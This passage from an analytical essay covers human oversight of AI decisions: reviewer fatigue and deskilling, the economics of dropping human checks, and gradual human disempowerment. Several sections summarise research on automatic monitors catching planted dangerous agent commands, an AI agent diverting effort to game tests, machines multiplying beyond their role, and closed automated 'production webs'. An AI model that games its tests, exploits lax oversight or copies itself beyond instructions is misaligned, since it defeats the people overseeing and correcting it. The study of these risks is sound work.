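The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial was large enough for its results to make an overall drop as steep as the Polish one unlikely.

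Differences between the trials might explain their results. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, and may have searched less carefully on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors lost the AI altogether and had time to readjust. If the Polish doctors did search less carefully, their study measured attention more than skill, and attention may be easier to recover. The Norwegian trial deserves more weight at present because it started before the Polish study came out and its comparisons were planned in advance.

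### What this means for planners and plant operators

Approving an agent's commands is similar to approving purchase orders, since both involve long runs of harmless requests and a rare bad one. Some mistakes are easier for a planner to catch than others. A planner would notice an order for 4,000 kettles instead of 400 far more easily than a tired programmer would notice a dangerous line of code. An order for 520 would be harder to spot, and the planner might not learn for weeks that it was wrong, whereas the programmers in the laboratory could run the code and see the result at once.

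Colonoscopy is more like control-room work, since both involve searching a screen for signs of trouble. But the doctors still guided the camera and examined the bowel themselves, while the AI only marked places for them to check. The operators in Yokkaichi used to set two valves by hand and now leave them to software. Handing over a task completely could erode skill much more than the colonoscopy studies suggest. However, plant operators can practise on a simulator without putting anyone at risk.

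### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal while following long records of what the agent is doing and judging each request. Users cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. They also do less of the work themselves and lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

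Human supervision may weaken through a feedback loop. Developers train many AI systems on human ratings and approvals. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which make the next approval even less careful. An agent might also learn which failures its supervisors rarely notice.

Each link is plausible, but the source is a position paper that presents the loop as a possibility. Much of its evidence on declining skill concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, so it doesn't isolate the effect of supervising AI. The loop also depends on how a firm trains its software. Alibaba trains DeepStock in a simulator that replays past demand, so a planner's careless approval doesn't affect its training. A purchasing agent built on a language model and tuned on its users' approvals would be much more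 vulnerable to the loop.

People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, but the evidence is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code did change how they supervise it, yet in the laboratory, people who often delegated work to agents found no more hidden mistakes than anyone else. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

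Weak supervision can be worse than none if people believe in it, as Ben Green argues about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that human oversight does not reliably prevent harm, so a rule requiring it gives agencies a "false sense of security". They can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the results by pointing to the person who signs off.

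Overestimating how many errors reviewers catch could greatly affect a company's decisions. Suppose a purchasing system makes 100 serious errors a year that cost £50,000 each. If the board believes that reviewers catch 90% of them, it expects to lose £500,000 a year and may well approve the system. If reviewers actually catch 14%, the loss is £4.3 million. Without reviewers, the board would have expected to lose the full £5 million and might have rejected the system or demanded better limits on it.

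Green's argument does not hold where people do catch errors, as the merchants did with new products. Companies also bear the losses from many of their own mistakes, which gives them more reason than a government agency to check whether human review works. Laws may still require human review without requiring companies to show that it works. Under the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems are supposed to stay alert to automation bias, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

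### What might help the supervisor

Some evidence suggests that better displays help. In the forecasting experiment described earlier, showing people which data the algorithm had used cut their errors by 25%. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong, and that people may trust a system more just because it offers one. Bainbridge noted that a display ideal for normal running can hide the start of a fault.

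Deliberate pauses force people to think before they approve. For example, a planner might have to write down a quantity before seeing the software's figure. The *International AI Safety Report* lists measures against mental shortcuts among the possible remedies for automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. One extra minute on each of a million orders would also again require the work of 417 people, so a firm can use pauses for only a few decisions. Saving people's attention for larger questions may work better. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its individual requests, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

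Research into fatigue supports rotation and breaks, as does Anthropic's test, in which the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from 17% to 5%. The same test suggests that the benefit is limited, because even if every tester had been as fresh as those at the start, more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. This follows from her account of how skill fades, but regular practice may not be enough. The doctors in the Polish study still did nearly half of their examinations without the AI after it was introduced, so if the drop in detection was real, regular unaided practice did not prevent it. Simulators are also limited because nobody can program a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore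 recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of fixed responses.

AI that helps with checking has the strongest results, led by the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. It also did well against deliberate attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic used such attacks to improve it. In these tests, though, the AI checked instead of a person. The laboratory study gives some support for combining AI and human checking, because participants readily dealt with a mistake once a failed check had pointed it out. An automatic check may share blind spots with the system it examines, and somebody still has to notice if it stops working. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

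A firm can measure how well its supervisors catch errors by planting some. Mitchell and colleagues propose this to detect tired reviewers and give them a break or retraining, but acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures could make operators distrust a system, so the planted errors should be rare. If the kettle retailer's software flagged 10,000 orders a week, including 20 fake ones, the fakes would total about 1,000 a year, enough to estimate the reviewers' catch rate to within about three percentage points. The ordering system would have to block the fake orders even when a reviewer approved them.

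## Why firms stop paying for supervision

A firm that measures how many errors its reviewers catch can also work out whether the reviewers earn their wages. Reviewing a decision pays if

p × L × d > c,

where p is the probability of an error, L is the part of the resulting loss that the firm itself bears, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c is the cost of the review. Because L leaves out whatever suppliers, customers and strangers lose, a firm can have good reasons to drop a check that society would want it to keep.

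### A check worth $3 to the firm and $6 to society

Suppose a retailer's ordering software makes a serious error in 0.5% of its decisions. Each error costs the retailer $1,000 and its suppliers and customers another $1,000 between them. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and costs $5 per decision.

| | Retailer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per error | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Average loss that a review avoids | 0.005 × $1,000 × 0.6 = $3 | 0.005 × $2,000 × 0.6 = $6 |
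| Cost of the review | $5 | $5 |
| Net result per review | −$2 | +$1 |

The retailer drops the check. Over a million decisions a year, this saves it $2 million and costs suppliers and customers $3 million. The retailer would save money by keeping the check only if it bore more than five-sixths of each loss. A retailer that kept the check anyway would have to compete with rivals whose costs were $2 lower per decision.

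A firm that stops reviewing is not always pushing costs onto others, because tired or overly trusting reviewers may catch very little. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, a review would reduce total losses to the firm and everyone else by only $1.36, and both the firm and society would be better off without it.

The retailer can also check selectively. Suppose the software can pick out the riskiest 10% of decisions, which contain 80% of the errors. One in 25 of these decisions is wrong, so a review saves the retailer $24 and society $48 on average, and is worth keeping for both. Among the other 90%, about one decision in 900 is wrong, and a review is worth less than $5 to either. The retailer's interests still differ from society's for decisions with an error rate between about 0.4% and 0.8%, but these may be a small share of all decisions.

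As software improves, the error rate p falls and fewer decisions justify a review. That is a sound reason to stop reviewing, but the retailer knows p only because it has been checking. Reviewing a random 1% of a million decisions would cost $50,000 a year and find about 30 errors, enough to notice if p doubled. A firm that stops checking altogether would learn of such a change only through its losses.

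### Why better software makes managers look less

Managers often stop examining decisions long before anyone abolishes the review. Aghion and Tirole's model explains why. An informed boss gets B, while one who approves the subordinate's proposal gets αB on average. Being informed therefore gains the boss the whole of B if the subordinate has found nothing, but only the difference between B and αB otherwise. The subordinate is informed with probability e, so being informed is worth

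(1 − αe)B

on average. The boss keeps investing in knowledge until the cost of a little more equals this value.

Suppose the best order is worth $100 and α is 0.9. For simplicity, suppose also that the cost of being informed with probability E is $50 × E². If the software improves, the planner who supervises it responds as follows:

| | Software informed half the time | Software informed nine times in ten |
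|---|---|---|
| Value to the planner of being informed | $55 | $19 |
| Probability that the planner is informed | 55% | 19% |
| Share of orders the software effectively settles | 23% | 73% |
| Average result per order, after the planner's costs | $60 | $83 |

The planner still has the right to overrule every order, but in practice the software now decides most of them. The firm gains $23 per order from the change, so nobody at the firm has a reason to complain.

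This result depends on α, which the planner in the example knows. α is harder to know when the planner is supervising an AI. Hadfield and Koh compare the goals that developers give an AI agent to an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify every situation in advance, and conclude that we can't be sure what such agents are optimising. If the true α were 0.5 instead of 0.9, being informed would still be worth $55 with the better software, and the planner should examine almost three times as many orders. A planner who rarely examines orders is also unlikely to discover that α is lower than assumed.

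In Aghion and Tirole's model, it makes sense for a boss to approve a proposal without understanding it because the proposal is better on average than doing nothing. They note that if some proposals could do real harm, an uninformed boss would demand evidence ruling those out before approving anything. A planner who approves orders unread is therefore assuming that disastrous orders are too rare to matter.

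Urgency weakens supervision further. Suppose the software's choice earns 80% of what the best choice would, and each day of investigation gives the planner a 10% chance of finding the best one. Waiting a day costs 80% of a day's best profit, in return for a 10% chance of earning another 20% of that profit on every remaining day. The expected gain equals the cost when 40 days remain, so the planner should approve the order without checking if the product will sell for only five weeks, but should do some investigation for a kettle that will sell for a year.

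Human attention is also limited. In his slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) considers people whose judgement gets worse as they monitor more situations, and shows how this can give the machine real authority. The paper of the same name finds that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

A firm should add AI agents only until the last one earns just enough to make up for the attention it takes from its supervisor. Aghion and Tirole's argument for going further, that a boss who is too busy to interfere encourages subordinates to find things out, does not apply to software. To know when to stop, a firm has to know how many agents one person can handle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

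### Who stays informed when the AI decides

Firms can also weaken supervision by how they divide authority. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a firm that can let either an employee or an AI make a decision. The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants. The employee can make an effort to find out what the options are worth, but has less reason to do so if the AI will decide anyway. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling asleep at the wheel.

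The model implies, oddly, that a firm that needs its employee's effort is more likely to leave the decision to the employee, spend less on making the AI reliable, and accept an AI that may be biased. An example (not taken from the paper) shows how a less reliable AI can be the better choice. Suppose an AI gets 80% of orders right and an alert planner corrects 70% of the rest, so that 94% end up right. The firm then improves the AI to 90%. The planner now has half as many errors to correct and stops checking, so only 90% of orders end up right. Without the planner's checks, the AI would have to get more than 94% right by itself to improve on the original result.

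The merchants who raised profits by correcting forecasts had the kind of authority that Athey and colleagues recommend, because the software had to use whatever they entered. The result fits the theory but doesn't test it, because the experiment had no group of merchants whose corrections the software could ignore.

Loss of effort also lowers d in the review condition. A firm that lets the AI decide and keeps a person to watch it may find a few years later that the person catches almost nothing. The firm can then show that the job isn't worth its cost, even though letting the AI decide may have caused the low catch rate.

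### A race between two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument from one firm to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work). They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly but the cost of verifying the result is not, because verification takes human time and experience.

Their core model ranks tasks by difficulty i, from 0 to 1. The cost of automating a task is i/K, where K combines computing power with the knowledge available to train software. The verification cost is

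w × t / S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the result of the decision becomes known, and S is the checker's experience. Time matters because somebody remains responsible until the result is known, even if the checking itself takes an hour. Firms automate a task when software costs less than a worker's wage, and can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget B. This gives four kinds of task:

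| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone", such as reordering a fast-selling kettle | "Runaway risk zone", such as choosing the suppliers to depend on for the next five years |
| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan zone", such as repairing the moulding machine | "Pure tacit zone", such as deciding whether to enter a new industry |

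Suppose software is cheaper than people for 40% of all tasks, and firms can afford to verify three-quarters of those. Doubling K makes software cheaper for 80% of tasks. If firms can afford to verify only half of those, the share of all tasks that are cheaper to automate but too expensive to verify rises from 10% to 40%, even though nobody has become worse at checking.

Automation may also reduce staff's ability to check the work. In the model, people gain experience by doing the work or practising on simulators, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. Suppose staff spend 60% of their time doing the work and lose 10% of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 0.6/0.1 = 6. If automation cuts the work to 20% of their time, it eventually falls to 2. The cost of verification is the daily wage times the days until results arrive, divided by experience. With a wage of $400 and results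 after 20 days, that cost rises from $1,333 to $4,000, so a firm with a budget of $2,000 can no longer afford the check. Half of the decline in experience takes about seven years, so the saving on junior staff appears in the accounts long before the damage.

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms are training fewer beginners, a problem they call the missing junior loop. They cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces work instead of assisting it. These findings support the claim about training, but they don't show that experienced staff have become worse at checking.

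Experienced staff also help make themselves unnecessary, because every correction they make is training data for the software. This lowers p, which makes the next review worth less to the firm. Experts could slow this down by refusing to share what they know, but each has reason to take the wages offered, since another expert probably would.

### The incentive to deploy unchecked

In Catalini and colleagues' account, expensive verification doesn't stop firms from automating. A firm chooses its verification budget to keep the following total as low as possible:

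verification spending + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × N.

Here N is the amount of work AI agents do, s is the share of it that somebody verifies, τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, and ℓ is the price the firm pays for unverified failures. If ℓ is close to zero, the firm spends as little as it can on verification. This is the same problem the retailer faced, with ℓ in place of L.

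The formula also implies that a firm with more agents should spend more on verification in total, because it has more to lose. However, other firms share some of the benefit by learning from the resulting tools and safety knowledge, so each firm has a reason to wait for others to pay.

### How much the model assumes

The argument is plausible, but several of its conclusions follow from its assumptions. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that their core model takes wages, the verification budget and the growth of K as given. The model also assumes that people do less of the work themselves as automation spreads, and that they gain experience only by doing the work or practising it, not by checking it. If a junior planner can learn from reviewing the software's orders, experience will fall more slowly than the model predicts.

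Catalini and colleagues treat wages less consistently. If wages are fixed, verification costs more when checkers have less experience. In an extension, they let experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so verification costs more when experts do it. By the same formula, a loss of experience would make verification cheaper. The effect of the missing junior loop on verification costs therefore depends on how experts' pay changes, which the paper doesn't estimate.

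In the model, an AI agent's work also counts as productive only if somebody can verify it. Alibaba's ordering software suggests that this assumption is too strict. The company cut its stock by an estimated 7% without anyone having to check each of a million product-warehouse pairs, because it could measure the overall result. The assumption fits better when a decision's results are slow or unclear, such as when a firm chooses a supplier for the next five years.

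Catalini and colleagues describe human supervision as dynamically unstable. But in their core equations, experience settles at a lower level rather than collapsing, and alignment falls to zero only if people stop supervising entirely while the gap persists. They give historical examples but don't estimate how fast the gap is growing.

In the BIS working paper *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) questions whether more verification always helps. In the paper's model, an AI agent divides computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. If every firm pays for more verification, agents do more useful work, which leads firms to want more employees. Wages then rise, further useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents partly return to gaming tests. Spending more on verification may therefore fail to make people better off,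 but a small, coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can, because it reduces gaming without sacrificing useful output.

The wage effect requires an agent that weighs its owner's profits against its own score, which ordinary ordering software doesn't do. But Pinter also concludes, much as Catalini and colleagues do, that each firm takes the risk of an economy-wide loss as given, although all the firms together raise it. For a rough sense of scale, Pinter used AI models' opinions of plausible inputs rather than measurements. Their central answers implied a probability of such a loss between 0.1% and 1.3%.

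### If checking becomes cheap

The retailer's conflict with society would disappear if a machine could do the checking. Suppose an automatic check costs 10 cents per decision and catches 60% of errors. It saves the retailer $3 per decision, so the retailer keeps it. The remaining error rate is 0.2%. Adding a human review would then cost $5 and save society only $2.40, so both the retailer and society would be better off without it.

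Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, which suggests that this is realistic for some tasks. Checking can also be far easier than doing the work. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which people can verify without knowing how the AI found it. They also expect tamper-proof records of what an agent did and which data it used to make checking cheaper.

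They are much more sceptical of using AI to verify AI, because the two may share blind spots. Suppose software makes 1,000 errors and tests suggest that the check catches 90%, which would leave 100. If 300 of the errors come from a flaw that the check shares, it misses all 300 and catches 90% of the other 700, so 370 get through. Anthropic's experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands, and a similar model might find the agent's own mistakes harder to spot. Even so, a check that catches 63% of errors would be better than a reviewer who catches 13.6%.

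Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for shared errors is large but don't measure it. They also count any check that a metric can capture as part of the automated work and reserve the word "verification" for what remains, so verification stays scarce partly by definition. A firm can reduce shared errors by using a check that works differently, such as a fixed price limit, or one with a different aim. *Behavioural feasible set* cites research by Dewatripont and Tirole on organisations in which rival advocates limit each other's selective use of information. A second system rewarded for finding faults in the first might do the same for purchase orders.

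### Where firms have handed over decisions, and where they have pulled back

Firms have mostly handed over decisions to automated systems where a single error does little damage and the result is soon visible. Alibaba and Amazon did so with inventory orders. Google's data-centre operators wanted more automation to reduce their own work, so the effort of review mattered there too. All three companies bear much of the loss from their own mistakes here, so the wish to shift losses onto others can't explain most of what they did.

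British financial firms, whose errors can be much larger, have kept people more involved. Only 2% of those surveyed had agents acting with limited real-time human involvement. The review condition predicts this pattern when L is high, though regulation and caution about new technology could also produce it.

Amazon may have restored human review, but the facts are in dispute. Its main shopping site went down for six hours in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting about recent outages listed a new use of generative AI among the contributing factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon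 began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. Even so, one of its executives had promised "controlled friction". The evidence suggests that Amazon tightened some controls after expensive failures, but not that it reversed its general move towards automation. An outage of its own shop immediately costs Amazon sales, so it has good reason to pay for these checks.

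Fear of large losses protects a firm only if it recognises the risk. Knight Capital had left its $2 million limit unconnected although its own money was at stake. Zillow, a US property company, used a pricing model that systematically overvalued the homes it bought. Its home-buying business collapsed in 2021, and Catalini and colleagues cite it as an example of hidden risk. Both companies bore heavy losses themselves, so L, the size of the loss, was large. They more likely underestimated p, the probability of the loss, and making firms pay for the harm they cause would not by itself correct that error.

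Very large losses create a different problem, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose one decision in 10 million causes a loss of $500 million, and a reviewer would catch 60% of such cases. Each review is worth $30 to society but at most $1.20 to a firm with $20 million in assets, so the firm won't pay $5 for it even if the law makes it liable for the whole loss. The 2003 blackout fits this pattern in part, because the Ohio utility where it started probably had little financial reason to consider losses as far away as Canada when it decided how much to spend on its control room.

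### When customers or insurers pay for the check

Customers can sometimes persuade a firm to keep reviewing decisions. In the retailer's example, the people who bear the other half of the loss gain $3 from each review, while the retailer loses $2. If they pay the retailer $2.50 per review, both sides are better off. This is easiest with one large customer who can write review into the contract, and much harder when the loss falls on thousands of people who would each save a fraction of a cent.

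The customer also has to know that the review takes place and catches errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that if buyers can't tell verified work from unverified work, the unverified work will drive out the verified work because it is cheaper. British financial firms that rely on their AI suppliers' assurances are already poorly placed to tell the difference.

Insurance could help if liability law makes the retailer compensate outsiders. An insurer that covers the outsiders' half of the losses would expect to pay $5 per decision without review and $2 with it. If the insurer passes on the difference, review saves the retailer $3 in premiums and $3 in its own losses, which is more than the $5 that review costs. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, review saves the retailer only the $3 in its own losses, so the retailer drops it. A policy that also covered the retailer's own losses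 at a flat price would leave it with no reason to review decisions.

Catalini and colleagues expect a large market to develop in which suppliers of AI agents compete on their ability to guarantee results and pay for failures, but they don't show that insurers have yet made firms keep human reviewers. They also call for standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit, so that insurers can price the risk. To offer the retailer a discount, an insurer would need to know how often the retailer's software goes wrong and how many errors its reviewers catch, and a firm that has stopped reviewing decisions has little of that information.

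## What society may lose when production no longer needs people

A retailer that stops reviewing its software's orders still depends on people, because its customers earn most of their money by working. Governments depend on the same people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence may protect ordinary people more than voting or boycotts do, and that AI could end it. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

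1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of them can function without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
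5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps for good, and in the end might struggle even to feed themselves.

Society can lose human oversight without any AI system rebelling, if companies and governments just keep choosing the cheaper or faster option, as the retailer did when it dropped its reviews.

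### Why institutions need people

School funding is an example of this implicit influence. Suppose a government spends £100,000 on a child's education and later collects £150,000 in extra tax because the child grows up to earn more. Even a ruler who cares nothing for children has a reason to build schools. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to £20,000, that reason disappears, and the schools depend on voters or on the ruler's goodwill.

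A dictatorship also needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order or side with a crowd. With automated surveillance and weapons, it would need far fewer of them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people decide how to spend £90 of every £100 an economy produces. Decades later, output is five times as large, and people decide how to spend £150 of the £500. The rest goes on data centres, power stations and machines that AI-run companies order from each other. This could look like a boom, because people can buy two-thirds more than before, but they are relatively disempowered, because their share of the spending decisions has fallen from 90% to 30%. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if the AI-run companies bid up the price of land and energy until households can no longer afford enough of either.

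The economy is still a long way from not needing people. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that labour's share of output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. But *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses a different official series, in which labour's share has fallen about 19% since its peak in 1960 (a share of 65% would drop to about 53%), first because of globalisation and automation and later because of a few very successful firms. If people's influence depends on their labour as closely as the argument implies, they should already have lost some of it. Kulveit and colleagues don't test this, though it would be one of the few ways to check the theory against the past.

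A society can depend on machines without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents people's effective influence as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (strong), and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A country whose engineers can't run the power grid without software is dependent, but it isn't disempowered as long as its government can change the software's goals or replace the supplier. The definition is useful, but nobody has measured the number, and the paper acknowledges that people will disagree about which kinds of influence should count.

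The loss could start before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. These teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects values that people working without AI would not have expressed. People would still hold every job, so employment figures would not show the loss.

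### Would owners, voters and consumers keep their power?

People own the companies that own the AI, but that may not keep them in charge. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live well on investments, but cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost out to entrepreneurs. If a family's land is worth 1% of an economy and gains 2% a year while the economy grows by 10% a year, the family's share will fall to about half a per cent after nine years.

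This example is weaker than it looks. The aristocrats lost power to other people, not to machines, and a family that had bought shares in the factories could have kept its position. The example supports the narrower conclusion that a few owners may keep their power while most people, who have little capital, lose theirs.

Most people would then have to rely on their votes. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such a government needs its citizens' cooperation less and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has used oil money to provide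 citizens with jobs and services. But neither country lets its people choose their ruler, so the comparison does support the idea of relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little say. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from.

*Position* argues that states should pass the proposed tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government funded by AI taxes needs its citizens' work less, which is the problem the tax is supposed to solve. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because redistribution protects incomes by making people rely on the state, so their safety depends more on elections. They still list taxes on AI revenue among the possible remedies, and without such a tax, people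 would have neither income nor leverage.

Consumers have the least secure position because their choices count only in proportion to what they spend. A boycott by people who account for 30% of spending threatens a company less than one by people who account for 90%.

### If every system does as it is told

People can lose control even if each AI system follows its owner's instructions. Suppose 1,000 companies each tell their software to cut costs, and each replaces staff who cost it £3 million a year. Each company saves that £3 million and loses only the little that its own staff used to spend on its products. Together, however, the companies remove £3 billion a year in wages from their customers' incomes. All 1,000 systems did what their owners wanted, and no owner could have prevented the result by giving a different order.

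Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual systems obedient is not enough. That seems right, but obedience would still help a great deal. For example, they suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests and keep up with the pace of automated decisions, and these delegates would be worthless if they didn't follow instructions.

### Can society push back?

Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or limit their autonomy in particular fields. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a rule when the activity it prevents is more valuable. Countries that give up the benefits of that activity may also fall behind those that don't.

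The strength of this pressure depends on how much oversight costs. If it slows a country's growth from 3% a year to 2.9%, the economy will be about 2% smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, which few voters would notice. If it slows growth from 10% to 5%, the economy will be 61% smaller. Evidence from companies suggests that the cost varies and can even be negative. At the spare-parts chain, for example, merchants raised profits by correcting sales forecasts. Rules that require human oversight only where it adds value should be much easier to sustain than rules that require it everywhere.

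Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to the theory. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people notice what is happening, interpret it and organise against it. Their beliefs can matter more than the facts. For example, a sound bank can fail if enough customers think it will and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise cause strikes, bans or political upheaval well before AI can do most people's jobs. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed threshold in AI development.

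This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. It is less damaging to the warning, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and they think intervention is still possible. They answer that the same companies and states would be gaining influence over public opinion as people lost economic power. So the disagreement is partly about timing. Resistance is most likely to work while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting, since a strike by workers whom software has already replaced wouldn't disrupt production. Jedlička's history also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a violent conflict over AI would itself be a disaster.

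### A business that runs itself

The argument so far assumes that companies could one day operate without people. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) starts with a small business that can nearly do so already, since no step from production to sale requires a person. Software collects news stories from the web, sorts them by topic, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. It can also adjust its selection based on which stories readers share, and change the price with demand. New customers sign up through an online form.

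Companies have managers because owners can't write a rule for every situation. A buyer ordered to pay £800 a tonne for steel will overpay when the price drops to £700. A rule to buy at the lowest price fixes that, but a buyer who follows it will ignore rumours that the cheapest supplier is in trouble with regulators. Owners therefore give managers discretion, and the law controls how managers use it by imposing duties of loyalty and care.

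If software can calculate the right decision, discretion loses its value and those duties have less to govern. Fagan expects managers to become more like trustees, who protect property instead of deciding what to do with it. A company could split off the parts that run on fixed rules into separate entities, each governed by detailed instructions in its founding documents. Fagan points out that nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator by hand. Similarly, the directors of an automated tax-filing service might only have to confirm that its software is up to date and still better than human specialists.

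The calculator is a poor comparison for many business decisions because, unlike ordering software, it has no goal that somebody could have set wrongly. Fagan concedes that every company today still relies on managers' discretion, because some changes can't be foreseen. Fagan bases the prediction on AI's rapid progress over the past decade.

Suppose the newsletter runs by itself and the record of who owns it disappears. The software would keep collecting money, and it might pay no tax, which would let it undercut competitors that do. The economist Tyler Cowen describes a related case in which an AI agent creates other agents that nobody asked for, and he suggests that the new agents belong to no one.

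Fagan would assign owners using old rules of property law:

| Situation | Who owns the AI | Older example |
|---|---|---|
| Its origin is known | Whoever owns the system that created it | A calf belongs to the owner of the cow |
| Its origin is unknown, but it runs on one firm's private servers | That firm | Beavers often belong to the owner of the land where they build |
| Its origin is unknown and it runs in a public cloud | The first person to gain decrypted access | A wild animal belongs to whoever catches it |

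The table's reasoning is economic. A company will invest less in useful software if it can't keep what the programs that software creates earn, and somebody has to pay the tax. If catching a stray system costs more than the system is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

Existing law still puts people in charge of companies. In Delaware, for example, every company director must be human. But Fagan points to a possible gap in the rules for limited liability companies, a simpler type of firm. A US model law lets such a company continue for 90 days without any members, and what happens after that is uncertain. New York allows 180 days, or whatever period the company's agreement sets.

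These rules would give almost every automated business a human owner, who could collect the profits and, with access to the code, sell the business or switch it off. Aghion and Tirole would call this formal authority. To have real authority, the owner would need to understand what the business is doing, and a person who acquires a stray newsletter by decrypting it may have no idea why it picks its stories. Fagan judges the rules by whether they encourage investment and prevent tax avoidance, so the analysis does not cover this problem.

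Human owners might not prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies because they respond faster. Over time, these companies form a closed "production web" that needs neither human workers nor human customers, and so has no commercial reason to avoid harming people.

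Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers can't perfectly tell them apart from normal ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines produce only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on buyers being unable to spot the mutants. A company that audits what its machines produce would avoid it, so the model supports inspection.

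*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes building corporations around AI agents and responds to the objection that this would speed up disempowerment. It argues that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that other protections against disempowerment will have to be political. This is a reasonable defence of a legal proposal, but it leaves the hardest part of the problem to governments.

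### Can a planner know enough?

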